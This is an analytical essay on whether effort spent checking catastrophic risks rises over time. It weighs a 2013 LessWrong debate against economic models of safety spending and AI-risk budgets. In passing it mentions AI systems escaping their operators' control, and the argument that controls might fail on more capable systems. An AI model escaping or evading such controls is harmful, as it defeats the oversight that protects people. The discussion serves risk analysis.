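# Does the share of skilled effort spent on checking risks grow over time, and is it enough for AI catastrophe?

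## The claim and what it measures

Risk checking is skilled work to find out whether an activity could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Examples include a physicist calculating whether a new bomb could ignite the atmosphere and a computer scientist looking for ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system might escape its operators' control. In 2013, a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the future of AI, claimed that the amount of risk checking per hour of skilled work will probably rise over time. If he was right and the rise goes far enough, the dangers of advanced AI will receive nearly the best attention humanity can give them, even without a special effort now.

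Luke Muehlhauser had opened the discussion with a post titled *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. He asked whether "elites", meaning the world's leading decision-makers, would cope with human-level AI without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. The commenter was Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Muehlhauser named him in *Elites and AI* (June 2013), a collection of opinions on the same question.

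Sinick compared future risk checking with that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and, as far as he knew, dismissed the idea without much double-checking. He expected later generations to do better because "risk checking per hour of human capital available" would rise. Human capital means people's skill and knowledge, which can be roughly measured in hours of skilled work. Another commenter doubted the trend, arguing that the safety reviews of the atomic bomb and a later particle collider suggested the opposite.

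### The argument in steps

Sinick gave some of his reasons in the original comment and others in answers to critics further down the thread. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Information about the danger spreads. The dangers of AI were on few minds at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field got its name; they were on more minds by 2013, and would be on more still.
2. People enjoy working on important problems.
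3. Risk checking is more important than most of what those people would otherwise be doing.
4. Political leaders have advisers, the advisers listen to scientists, and sufficiently rational leaders will give safety researchers grants and prestige.
5. So the amount of risk checking per hour of skilled work rises.
6. The change comes early enough, well before the creation of advanced AI is imminent.

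Prominence drives all this. A problem is prominent to the extent that people who could work on it, or fund work on it, know about it and take it seriously. Sinick assumed that prominence turns into effort fairly smoothly, but several replies disputed this.

One commenter could not imagine most people finding AI safety more glamorous than building a robot. He gave the example of software managers, who struggle to get programmers to write unit tests, the small checks that each part of a program works. Important work can be dull, and Sinick's second and third steps produce checkers only if people enjoy the important work available to them. Sinick replied that it might be enough for 10% or fewer of those working on AI to work on safety, and that some researchers prefer to stand out in a small field.

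That is a reasonable answer, but it gives a fixed level, while the original claim was that the share grows over time. Sinick offered no derivation for the 10% figure. A field's share could rise for decades and reach 10% only after the dangerous system has arrived, or it could stay at 10% and never grow.

Another reply was that incentives discourage checking. Whoever slows down to check personally loses money, pride and the chance to publish first, while the whole world shares the harm from carelessness, as with climate change. A third participant thought AI differed because the careless party would die too, which should make people more careful. The objector answered that people told of a danger to themselves do not automatically change what they do. The step about grants and prestige also relied on Sinick's belief that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and increasingly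 so. Critics replied that power is evidence of skill at gaining power. Sinick conceded that his claim was not obvious and said he would try to come back with detailed evidence.

People who agreed that leaders would eventually take notice disagreed about the last step, timing. One participant worried that once the signs were visible, too little time would remain for the basic research. The cryptographer Wei Dai was more pessimistic. He suggested that rewards and punishments, trade and legal institutions might all work well on AI systems up to roughly human ability, then fail on more capable ones. Their early success would reassure people, draw money into making AI more capable, and reduce work on the harder forms of control. AI risk could then become more prominent while the most useful kind of checking shrank. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Muehlhauser quoted among the optimists in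 *Elites and AI*, expected each new control problem to follow slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, so that people would get practice. He also thought that poor control would make systems less useful, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix it. The two men disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, a question that counting safety researchers cannot settle.

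### Why extra effort would add little

Sinick argued that humanity would respond to AI risk in a near-optimal way, which is compatible with the risk being high. In his example, people correctly see that building an AI would cause human extinction with 99% probability, and they adopt policies to prevent it. Nobody is negligent, but at some point in the next 10,000 years the policies fail and everyone dies.

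Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes a special effort beyond what society does by default, and let *p\** be the lowest probability that any feasible effort could achieve. Special effort can then reduce the probability by at most *p* − *p\**. Sinick claims that this difference is small, whatever the size of *p*. For example, if the default risk is 30% and the lowest achievable risk is 29%, special effort can reduce the risk by at most one percentage point. If the default risk is 10% and the lowest achievable risk is 1%, special effort can reduce it by up to nine points, so extra work matters more in this case even though the default risk is lower.

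A rising share of checking does not by itself make *p* − *p\** small, because the share could rise and still be far below the optimum. Sinick's conclusion also requires the share to end up near the optimum, and of all his steps this has the least support in the thread. His use of "default" is also somewhat circular. Information about the danger spreads because particular people spread it, and if they stopped because they expected the world to recognize the danger anyway, the default would get worse.

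Yudkowsky started from the opposite view. In an October 2013 conversation, which MIRI (2014) published as a transcript, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own. He did not particularly expect that to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it".

### Shulman's argument for hope

Muehlhauser's post already contained a more general case for optimism, before Sinick wrote his comment. Muehlhauser credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, while noting that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details and that he himself did not endorse the argument. It goes as follows:

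- If visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures. They took effective measures against asteroids and devote large resources to climate change, and with AI their own selfish interests favour caution more than they do with climate.
- Visible signals probably will precede it. New ideas often need years of tweaking, and performance in vision, speech and games has mostly improved along smooth curves.
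- So elites will probably take safety measures.
- If they do, things will go fine. Leaders can find good expert opinion through simple cues such as Nobel prizes, the designs that are easiest to build may also be the easiest to direct, early AI systems can help with safety research, and arms races are not insurmountable.

Muehlhauser warned that the argument as stated is not deductively valid. One weakness is that "probably" wears thin along a chain. Suppose there is an 80% chance of visible signals, an 80% chance of safety measures given the signals, and an 80% chance that the measures work. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. (The 80% figures are invented.)

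He then gave three reasons why the argument did not comfort him much. Elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%. He also thought the safety measures would probably be insufficient. The third reason holds even if Sinick is right about the growing share of risk checking, since the work may still be too little. In June, Muehlhauser returned to the question in his title and answered "probably not".

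Sinick soon found evidence against his own optimism. MIRI asked him to study how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (MIRI, 2013) reports the first results. It compares these events with AGI on six features, including unpredictable timing, little prior experience, a hard problem of global coordination, and strong personal reasons for policy-makers to succeed. Of the cases Sinick examined in any detail, the 2008 financial crisis came closest to AI in scale. He called the decisions behind it a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal with AI risk successfully.

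Two of his reasons bear on whether a prominent risk attracts effort. The first is that senior officials heard Brooksley Born, a US financial regulator, warn about excessive borrowing and ignored her. The second is that some risks belonged to no existing agency, so everyone could assume they were someone else's job. In both cases, information was available but did not lead to checking. Sinick added that even a 1% chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would count against elites, because they had every personal reason to be careful. But he thought the response to chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, might turn out to have been surprisingly fast.

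These results rest on limited evidence. The account of the financial crisis relies on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The cases also concern how well leaders performed, and nobody counted the hours spent checking risks. A crisis can happen even while the share of effort spent on checking is rising.

### Per hour of what?

Testing the claim requires a number, here called the checking ratio, which is the hours spent checking risks divided by the hours of skilled work. The ratio depends on whose skilled work is counted, and the participants in the thread switched between several possibilities without saying so.

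Sinick's original phrase, "human capital available", suggests a share of **all skilled work** in a society. This share measures whether civilisation as a whole is becoming more careful. It can rise because people check more food, bridges and medicines, even if nothing changes in AI.

His later remark about 10% of the people working on AI refers to a share of **skilled work in the field concerned**. This measure compares checkers, who examine a technology's risks, with builders, who make it more capable. Most people probably mean this measure when they ask whether safety is keeping up.

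A third denominator is **the amount of technology that needs checking**, such as the number of reactors, new chemicals or AI systems in use. The result is no longer a share of people's time, but it comes closer to measuring how much scrutiny each dangerous thing receives, which is what a worried member of the public would want to know.

The three can move in different directions. The following invented example assumes everyone works the same number of hours per week, so head counts can stand in for hours.

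| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 100 | 400 | × 4 |
| All skilled workers | 100 million | 100 million | none |
| Builders | 10,000 | 20,000 | × 2 |
| Systems to be checked | 100 | 1,000 | × 10 |
| Checkers per million skilled workers | 1 | 4 | × 4 |
| Checkers per builder | 1% | 2% | × 2 |
| Checkers per system | 1 | 0.4 | × 0.4 |

In the example, an optimist could report that the share of society's skilled effort spent on checking has quadrupled. Within the field, checkers rose only from 1% to 2% of the number of builders, and each system now gets less than half the attention it used to get. These measures differ because a ratio rises only when its numerator grows faster than its denominator. To keep one checker per system, the field would have needed 1,000 checkers, or 5% of the number of builders.

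Sinick's 10% would mean 2,000 checkers, or two per system, which looks generous by comparison. But after one more round of the same growth, with 40,000 builders and 10,000 systems, 10% would be 4,000 checkers, or 0.4 per system again. If checkers are a fixed percentage of builders, the number of checkers per system falls when the number of systems grows faster than the number of builders.

Counting systems is also an imperfect way to measure how much checking is needed. One careful study may cover a hundred near-identical products, and better tools may let one checker do the work of ten. But a more capable system may take far longer to examine than its predecessor. Ideally the denominator would be the hours of checking the systems require, but nobody knows how to count those in advance.

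The numerator is also hard to define, because whether work counts as risk checking depends on its purpose, and purposes are often mixed. In Christiano's commercially motivated control work, for example, an engineer who makes an AI system follow instructions may be preventing a disaster or may just be making a product that customers will pay for. Counting all such work as risk checking makes the ratio look healthy, while counting only work aimed at serious harm can make it look tiny. A review written mainly to reassure the public also takes skilled hours, but on a strict reading it should not count.

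### Under-supplied and insufficient

Even a perfect measurement of the trend would not show whether there is enough checking. "Enough" could mean that risk checking is not *under-supplied* or that it is *sufficient*, and either can be true without the other. Risk checking is under-supplied when one more unit of it would be worth more to society than it costs. It is sufficient when it brings the risk down to a stated acceptable level.

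In symbols, let *R*(*h*) be the probability of catastrophe after *h* hours of checking, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *c* the cost of one more hour. Checking is under-supplied if

[*R*(*h*) − *R*(*h* + 1)] × *L* > *c*,

and it is sufficient if *R*(*h*) is no higher than some limit *r* that society has set. Under-supply depends on how steeply the risk falls with more work, and sufficiency on how high the risk still is.

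Asteroids show that checking can be sufficient to meet a safety standard even when more of it would be worth paying for. A commenter on Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?* (2013) estimated that about $100 million of asteroid tracking had removed most of the expected losses from civilisation-wrecking impacts. He put the reduction in extinction risk at one in a million, which he considered generous. If a government had declared any extinction risk below one in 100,000 acceptable, asteroids would have met that standard before anybody built a survey telescope. But the tracking was still worth paying for. A one-in-a-million chance of losing seven billion people amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, so each death avoided cost about $14,000, far less than rich countries routinely spend to save a life.

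Sinick's 99% example is the reverse case. In it, humanity has done all the checking worth doing, so checking is not under-supplied, but it is still insufficient by any reasonable standard. More checking would change nothing, so the only remedy is for nobody to build the system.

The asteroid commenter's conclusion favours Sinick. He reasoned that, at the same price per unit of risk, removing a 9% chance of extinction would be worth at least $9 trillion, so governments, large foundations and scientists would surely not leave such a risk unaddressed. But he assumed that people had established the risk with high confidence and knew of a remedy that would work. Neither was true of AI in 2013, and a danger that experts dispute may attract much less money than its expected harm would justify.

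Later optimists have often made claims about how high the risk is, whereas Sinick's claim was about how little anyone could add to reducing it. In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" estimate in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans at 90%, even with no additional intervention from longtermists, the people who give great weight to the far future. The Alignment Newsletter summarised his interview together with three others, all with researchers who expected AI safety to be solved "by default", found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in ability unlikely. A person can hold either this view or Sinick's without the other, because a 10% chance of extinction is still far higher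 than the risk from asteroids, and if more work could lower it, that work would be well worth doing.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) is "very elastic to how much people try", as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports. He believes the risk could fall to 7% with the political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. If he is right, far too little effort goes into checking now. Even the effort he wants might not be enough, because few people would accept a 7% chance of existential catastrophe.

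## Economic models of how much a society spends on safety

Sinick expected more risk checking because the danger would become better known, while some economists expect it because people are getting richer. A household that already has food, heating and a car gains less from another thousand dollars than from the last, but its members still have only one life each, and that life has become more comfortable. If this reasoning holds, a society that grows richer will spend a larger share of its income on safety, even if it learns nothing new about the danger.

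In this argument, the denominator of the checking ratio is a society's whole income and workforce, the broadest it can be. The numerator includes more than risk checking, because "safety" in these models covers anything that keeps people alive, including airbags, vaccines and bans on dangerous processes.

### The value of survival

Let *c* be what a person consumes in a year and *u*(*c*) the utility, or wellbeing, she gets from it, on a scale where being dead counts as zero. A common formula is

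*u*(*c*) = *b* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

or *b* + ln *c* when γ = 1. The constant *b* reflects how good it is to be alive at all. The number γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. One more unit adds *u*′(*c*) = *c*^(−γ) to utility, so when consumption doubles, the worth of a further unit falls to a quarter if γ = 2, to a half if γ = 1, and to about 71% if γ = 0.5.

A year of life is worth *u*(*c*) in utility. Dividing by *u*′(*c*) converts that into goods, and dividing by *c* as well compares it with what the person consumes:

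*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*)*c*) = *b* × *c*^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ),

or simply *b* + ln *c* when γ = 1. In the table below, *b* differs between the rows so that each row starts at 4.

| γ | *b* | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.69 | 5.39 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.41 | 3 |

Suppose a person's consumption rises from 1 unit to 4. With γ = 2, the value she places on a year of life rises from 4 times her consumption to 19 times, or from 4 units of goods to 76. With γ = 0.5, that value rises only from 4 units to 12, which is a fall from 4 times her consumption to 3 times. The case for a growing safety share therefore requires γ to be at least 1, though that alone is not enough.

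### When the safety share rises

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, built a theory of economic growth on this ratio. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford University, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the final article as Jones (2016). The 2013 version starts with a game of Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research. With a small probability π the research kills them, and otherwise it raises their consumption by a fraction *g*. The expected gain is about (1−π) × *u*′(*c*) × *gc* and the expected loss is π × *u*(*c*), so research is worth the risk if

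*g* > π/(1−π) × *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*)*c*).

Suppose research raises consumption by 15% and carries a 1% risk of death. With γ = 2, the smallest gain worth that risk is about 4% for a generation whose consumption is 1, 9% when it is 2, and 19% when it is 4, so the two poorer generations go ahead with the research and the richest one stops. With γ = 0.5, the smallest acceptable gain falls from 4% to 3% as consumption rises, so every generation goes ahead.

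A society that stops research becomes safer without employing a single checker. Jones's fuller model is closer to Sinick's claim, because scientists and workers there divide their time between consumption goods and life-saving goods. The death rate is *h*^(−β), where *h* is the quantity of life-saving goods per person, so 1% more of them cuts the death rate by about β%. The best division of labour satisfies

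(safety workers) / (consumption workers) = β × (death rate) × (value of remaining life relative to consumption).

As people get richer, the last term rises if γ is above 1, but the death rate falls because earlier safety work succeeded. Suppose consumption doubles and the relative value of life rises from 4 to 9, as in the table. If the death rate halves, the right-hand side grows by an eighth and safety gains workers. If the death rate falls to a third, the right-hand side shrinks by a quarter and safety loses workers. Jones's condition for a permanently rising safety share is γ > 1 + β. If γ is between 1 and 1 + β, the share of people working on safety falls even though the value of life rises relative to goods.

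Jones checked this condition against data on health. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted US death rates fell by 1.2% a year while real health spending grew by 4.1% a year, which puts β at about 0.29 even if health spending caused the whole decline. So γ needs to exceed about 1.3. Many estimates from financial markets and labour supply are above that, but some studies of how people shift spending between years point to a γ below 1. The direct evidence on the value of life is also mixed. Two studies that followed it over time found it grew about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of 2, while a comparison across many studies found it grew more slowly than income.

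Health's share of research and development spending has risen, as predicted. In the US it rose from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007, and in a group of eight rich countries it rose from 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. These figures are good evidence that rich societies move skilled effort towards survival. Jones cautions that health spending is not the same as spending on saving lives, since it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads, and that something else may have caused the increase.

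A bigger gap for AI risk is that rising health budgets do not show that rich societies do more to check dangers such as a runaway AI system or an engineered plague. A patient who pays for a cancer drug gets the benefit herself, so as people grow richer they demand more treatment, which leads to more research. But nobody can buy protection from a runaway AI system or an engineered plague for themselves alone. These dangers impose an *external cost*, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity.

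### A hazard rate that rises and then falls

In Jones's fuller model new technology never makes the world more dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to add that possibility in a draft that he posted for comment in 2019, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and he later developed it with the Oxford-trained economist Philip Trammell. They work with the hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The catastrophe here is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. If the hazard rate at time *t* is δ(*t*), the chance of never suffering one is

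*S* = e^(−total risk), where the total risk is the sum of δ(*t*) over all future time.

A constant hazard rate, however small, adds up to an infinite total over time, which makes catastrophe certain in the end. Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough to keep that total finite.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a planner who decides for the whole world. Technology *A* grows at a steady rate and sets the most that people could consume. The planner lets them consume a fraction *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, through bans on risky processes, for example, or through systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

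δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

At a given *x*, better technology makes the world more dangerous. Lowering *x* makes it safer, with diminishing returns.

While people are poor and the hazard is low, the planner sets *x* = 1 and sacrifices no consumption. The hazard rate rises with technology. Eventually the future becomes valuable enough, and extra consumption adds little enough to welfare, that giving up some consumption for safety is worthwhile. From then on, the planner lowers *x* until the last bit of consumption given up is worth exactly as much as the resulting reduction in risk. The hazard rate then starts to fall. The authors call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar pattern in which pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop.

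γ again determines whether the hazard rate falls fast enough. On the planner's best path, the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilisation's future has to keep pace with the value of a 1% increase in consumption. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off while the value of extra consumption keeps shrinking. The hazard rate then has to shrink too, and the total risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate also falls eventually, but only in proportion to 1/*t*, so catastrophe remains certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles permanently at a positive level.

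The simulation uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and growth of 2% a year. It starts in 1949, when two superpowers could first fight a nuclear war, and has a hazard rate today of about 0.1% a year. The planner starts to sacrifice consumption around year 100, or about 2049. The formulas imply that in the long run the fraction of potential output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year, halving about every 58 years, so almost everything the economy could produce eventually goes to safety. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year because technology grows faster than this fraction falls.

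This path is a clear case of Sinick's rising share, chosen by a perfectly rational planner. The planner never puts in too little effort by its own standards, but the chance of surviving from today onwards is only about 65%, and few people would call a 35% chance of catastrophe acceptable.

The simulated planner spends nothing on safety today only because the formula leaves out very cheap first steps, so this result should not be taken as advice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if the first units of safety spending reduced the hazard enormously, some spending would be optimal from the start, and the long-run results would stay the same.

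Their main conclusion is that faster growth usually lowers the total risk, because it shortens the stay in each dangerous stage and makes society rich and careful sooner. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The summary of the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), describes the growth rate that minimises risk as typically positive and possibly high. This applies mainly to *state risk*, the danger of living with a technology that already exists. If developing a new technology is itself the dangerous step, as in Jones's roulette, faster growth can lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the 2025 version concedes that faster growth increases this kind of risk when the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation.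 The safest growth rate is then finite, though still above zero while any state risk exists.

### Poor policy, late policy and rivals

These results depend on someone choosing *x* well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what happens otherwise. The hazard rate is *A* × *x*, and safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2). If technology grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If it grows slightly faster than (1 + *t*), the total risk is infinite and survival is impossible, because policy does not respond to the faster growth.

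Late policy is less damaging than policy that never catches up. In a rough calculation with the simulation's numbers, if the planner started fifty years late, the hazard rate would rise from just under 0.2% to nearly 0.5% a year during the delay, and the chance of survival would drop from 65% to about 61% or lower. If the planner never imposed restraint, the hazard rate would rise forever.

The world also has no single planner. Suppose 25 equal countries decide separately, and each considers only the survival of its own people. Each loses all the consumption it gives up for safety but controls only a twenty-fifth of the hazard. With the same numbers, each would begin to sacrifice consumption roughly a century later than the planner, when the hazard rate had already passed 1% a year. Growing richer still brings safety in this example, but only after a much longer and more dangerous period.

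Carl Shulman, whose case for hope Muehlhauser had relayed in 2013, raised a more basic objection: rivalry drives dangerous spending at any level of wealth. The planner accepts danger only as a by-product of consumption, and wants less of both as people grow rich. But a state builds nuclear warheads to be stronger than its rival, not to raise its standard of living, and that motive does not fade with income as the desire for more consumption does. Growth pays for more safety and more warheads, and the value of γ does not determine which grows faster. Races between AI companies have a similar structure.

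Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this objection. They acknowledge that they assume optimal policy, and they cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley arguing that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal even by conventional standards. They reply that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of growth. Rivalry between great powers is plausibly such a failure. Shulman's objection seems to me a decisive reason not to treat the planner's path as a forecast of whether the safety share will rise.

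The philosopher David Thorstad objects that technology, rather than consumption, drives the risk. If a small laboratory can make a pathogen that kills everyone, it hardly matters how much the rest of the world cuts its consumption. Thorstad made this objection to an earlier draft, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model addresses it because technology now raises the hazard directly.

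The disagreement is now over the assumption that β exceeds α. Because *x* is consumption divided by *A*, the hazard rate can also be written as *k* × *A*^(α−β) × (consumption)^β. If β is larger than α, a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all further growth into safety becomes safer. If β is smaller, the hazard rate rises with new technology despite that sacrifice, and no amount of wealth helps unless consumption falls to zero. The paper assumes β > α because survival would otherwise be hopeless in its model. That is a sound reason to study the case, but it isn't evidence that β exceeds α in the real world.

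### A safety share that falls

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of a single AI company to show that a higher safety share is not always a sign of better policy. The model, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides the company's computing power, or compute, among research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and services for customers. It covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts. A regulator chooses the division that minimises the risk of losing control of AI, subject to limits on delay and on the services customers give up.

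Under Gan's baseline assumptions, the regulator's best plan lowers the ratio of safety compute to customer compute throughout the period, by at least 10% a month while the regulator is free to adjust both. The earlier safety knowledge is gained, the more danger it protects against. Meanwhile, a given share of compute does more for customers as the company adds chips and its models improve.

Gan names three assumptions that set this result against the growth models:

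- A unit of customer service counts the same at every date. In the growth models richer people care less about extra consumption, which favours safety later on. With a valuation of that kind, the direction of Gan's ratio would also depend on how the customers' share moved.
- The danger ends when the 18 months do. If some danger continues, the ratio falls more slowly, but this change alone does not reverse the fall.
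- Safety research learns from its share of compute, regardless of the amount. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of the company's total compute, growth in chips would no longer favour customers over safety.

The model starts with a company that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Gan assumed the 5%. The catastrophe probabilities are also inputs. The 75% at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 25% is a lower case. With the baseline limits, early safety work paid for by customers lowers the 75% to 51%, or the 25% to 14%. These results describe a scenario, and nobody has measured any of these risks.

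Whatever the exact numbers, a change in the checking ratio does not by itself show whether a company is becoming more careful. The safety share may fall because the company did the work early, as Gan's regulator would want, or because it lost interest, and it may rise because the company is getting more careful or because it started late. Telling these apart requires knowing how much danger remains and what the earlier work achieved.

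### How much spending would be worthwhile

The growth models describe a path over decades or centuries. Other economists have asked how much it would make sense to spend on AI risk now. Their starting point is the *value of a statistical life*, about $10 million in US government practice. It is a price for small risks: if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million to save one life on average. Applied to a larger risk, the arithmetic is

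1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person.

That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The figure is the value of removing the risk completely, and it counts only people already alive.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced activity when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Jones thinks it plausible that AI poses a catastrophic risk at least that large. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 were also protecting themselves and their families, which is a much weaker motive for funding AI safety research. Jones sees huge externalities in what AI companies do and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

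To get from the value of removing a risk to an amount worth spending, Jones needs to know what spending achieves. His baseline inputs are:

- a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction, realised once, after ten years;
- half of that risk is beyond the reach of any spending;
- spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be removed;
- future generations count for nothing.

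With these inputs, his model gives an optimal safety budget of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
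| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one present population | 29.5% |

Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, with risks between 0% and 2%. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the draws, and in 33% it was zero, mostly because the risk was small or hard to reduce.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 they start from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In Jones's baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole 1% would be worth only $100,000, less than the cost. The cause of the discrepancy appears to be a mismatch of units. His formulas count the benefit of ten years of spending and measure the value of a life in years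 of consumption, but they include only one year of the spending's cost.

Jones tests whether any spending is worthwhile by multiplying effectiveness (0.5), years (10) and the value of removing the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, well above the break-even point of 1. Without the factor of ten, the result is 0.3, so the best budget on his baseline inputs is zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were around 3% instead of 1%. Jones labelled this draft version 0.5, and changing the units may be easy, but until someone does, the headline percentages deserve little weight. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, which has about the same risk per decade, the planner also spends nothing yet.

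In Jones's set-up, even an unlimited safety budget would not be enough to eliminate the 1% risk of extinction, because spending can remove only half of it. Avoiding the remaining 0.5% would mean not building the system, as in Sinick's 99% example.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also consider that option in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025). They compare scenarios in which AI takes over most decisions, ranging from enormous abundance to human extinction, and ask how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to avoid the bad ones. The planner would pay a great deal even when extinction is unlikely, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The reason is the same ceiling on utility as before. When extra consumption adds little to an already good life, abundance cannot make up for a chance of extinction. Without the ceiling,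 abundance can be worth the risk, though the planner would still pay heavily to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is underinvesting in AI safety to an alarming degree. But putting a high price on removing a risk shows underinvestment only if spending can actually remove it. Divided among all Americans, $1 billion is about $3 each. At $10 million a life, that is worth spending if it lowers each American's chance of death by one in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline inputs imply that the first billion would lower it by only about one in 8 million, which is too little. A project two and a half times as productive would be worth funding, even without counting benefits to people abroad or in the future. Jones chose his effectiveness figures as a range to explore, not from any record of what safety research has achieved. The first well-chosen projects could easily do better than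 his average, or they could achieve nothing.

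## Why skilled people and firms build or check

In the economic models, a planner moves workers into safety whenever that is worthwhile. In real life, people choose their jobs and companies choose whom to hire, based largely on what they themselves gain. Sinick's argument depends on capable people choosing to work on important problems and on somebody paying them to do it.

### Who gains from a researcher's work

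Economists call protection from an AI catastrophe a *public good* because protecting one person leaves no less protection for others, and the protection can't be limited to those who paid for it. A company that funds a safety discovery therefore bears the whole cost but gets only the part of the benefit that comes from avoiding its own possible losses, whereas a company that funds a more capable system can sell it.

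An invented example shows how much a researcher's value to a company can differ from her value to the world. Suppose an AI accident would cost the world $1 trillion. The company that caused it would lose $50 billion, everything it owns, and other people would lose the rest. The company can hire a researcher for a year, either to build or to check. As a builder, she would add $2 million to its profits, give customers $1 million of value beyond what they pay, and raise the chance of the accident by one in a million. As a checker, she would lower that chance by one in 100,000.

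| | As a builder | As a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit | $2 million | none |
| Extra value for customers | $1 million | none |
| Expected accident cost to the company | up $0.05 million | down $0.5 million |
| Expected accident cost to the world, company included | up $1 million | down $10 million |
| Net gain to the company | $1.95 million | $0.5 million |
| Net gain to the world, company included | $2 million | $10 million |

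The company would pay almost four times as much for the builder, although the checker does five times as much good. Stricter liability law can't close this gap, because the company has only $50 billion to lose. A government, a charity, or the researcher herself has to care about the remaining $9.5 million. The researcher may take the checking job for less money because she thinks it matters.

The gap may not show up in salaries. If building and checking need the same skills, a company has to pay about the same for either, so it responds to the low private value of checking by creating fewer checking jobs. Safety and capability researchers at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) could therefore earn the same even if there were a severe shortage of checking. Low pay at a public institute or a nonprofit may mean that the employer is short of money, or that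 its staff like the work enough to accept less. Pay alone doesn't show whether important problems attract enough people, so it helps to know how people choose between jobs.

### Where talented people go

According to *The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991), people who could succeed in several careers, such as law, government or founding a company, choose the one where being slightly better than the next person pays most. This depends on three things. The first is the size of the market. An all-round athlete would rather be the tenth-best tennis player than the best volleyball player, because tennis has a larger market. The second is how widely people can spread their talent. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, while an inventor can put her idea into a product that sells everywhere. The third is how much of the value they create their contract lets them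 keep. Where an individual's output is hard to measure, talented people end up underpaid and look elsewhere.

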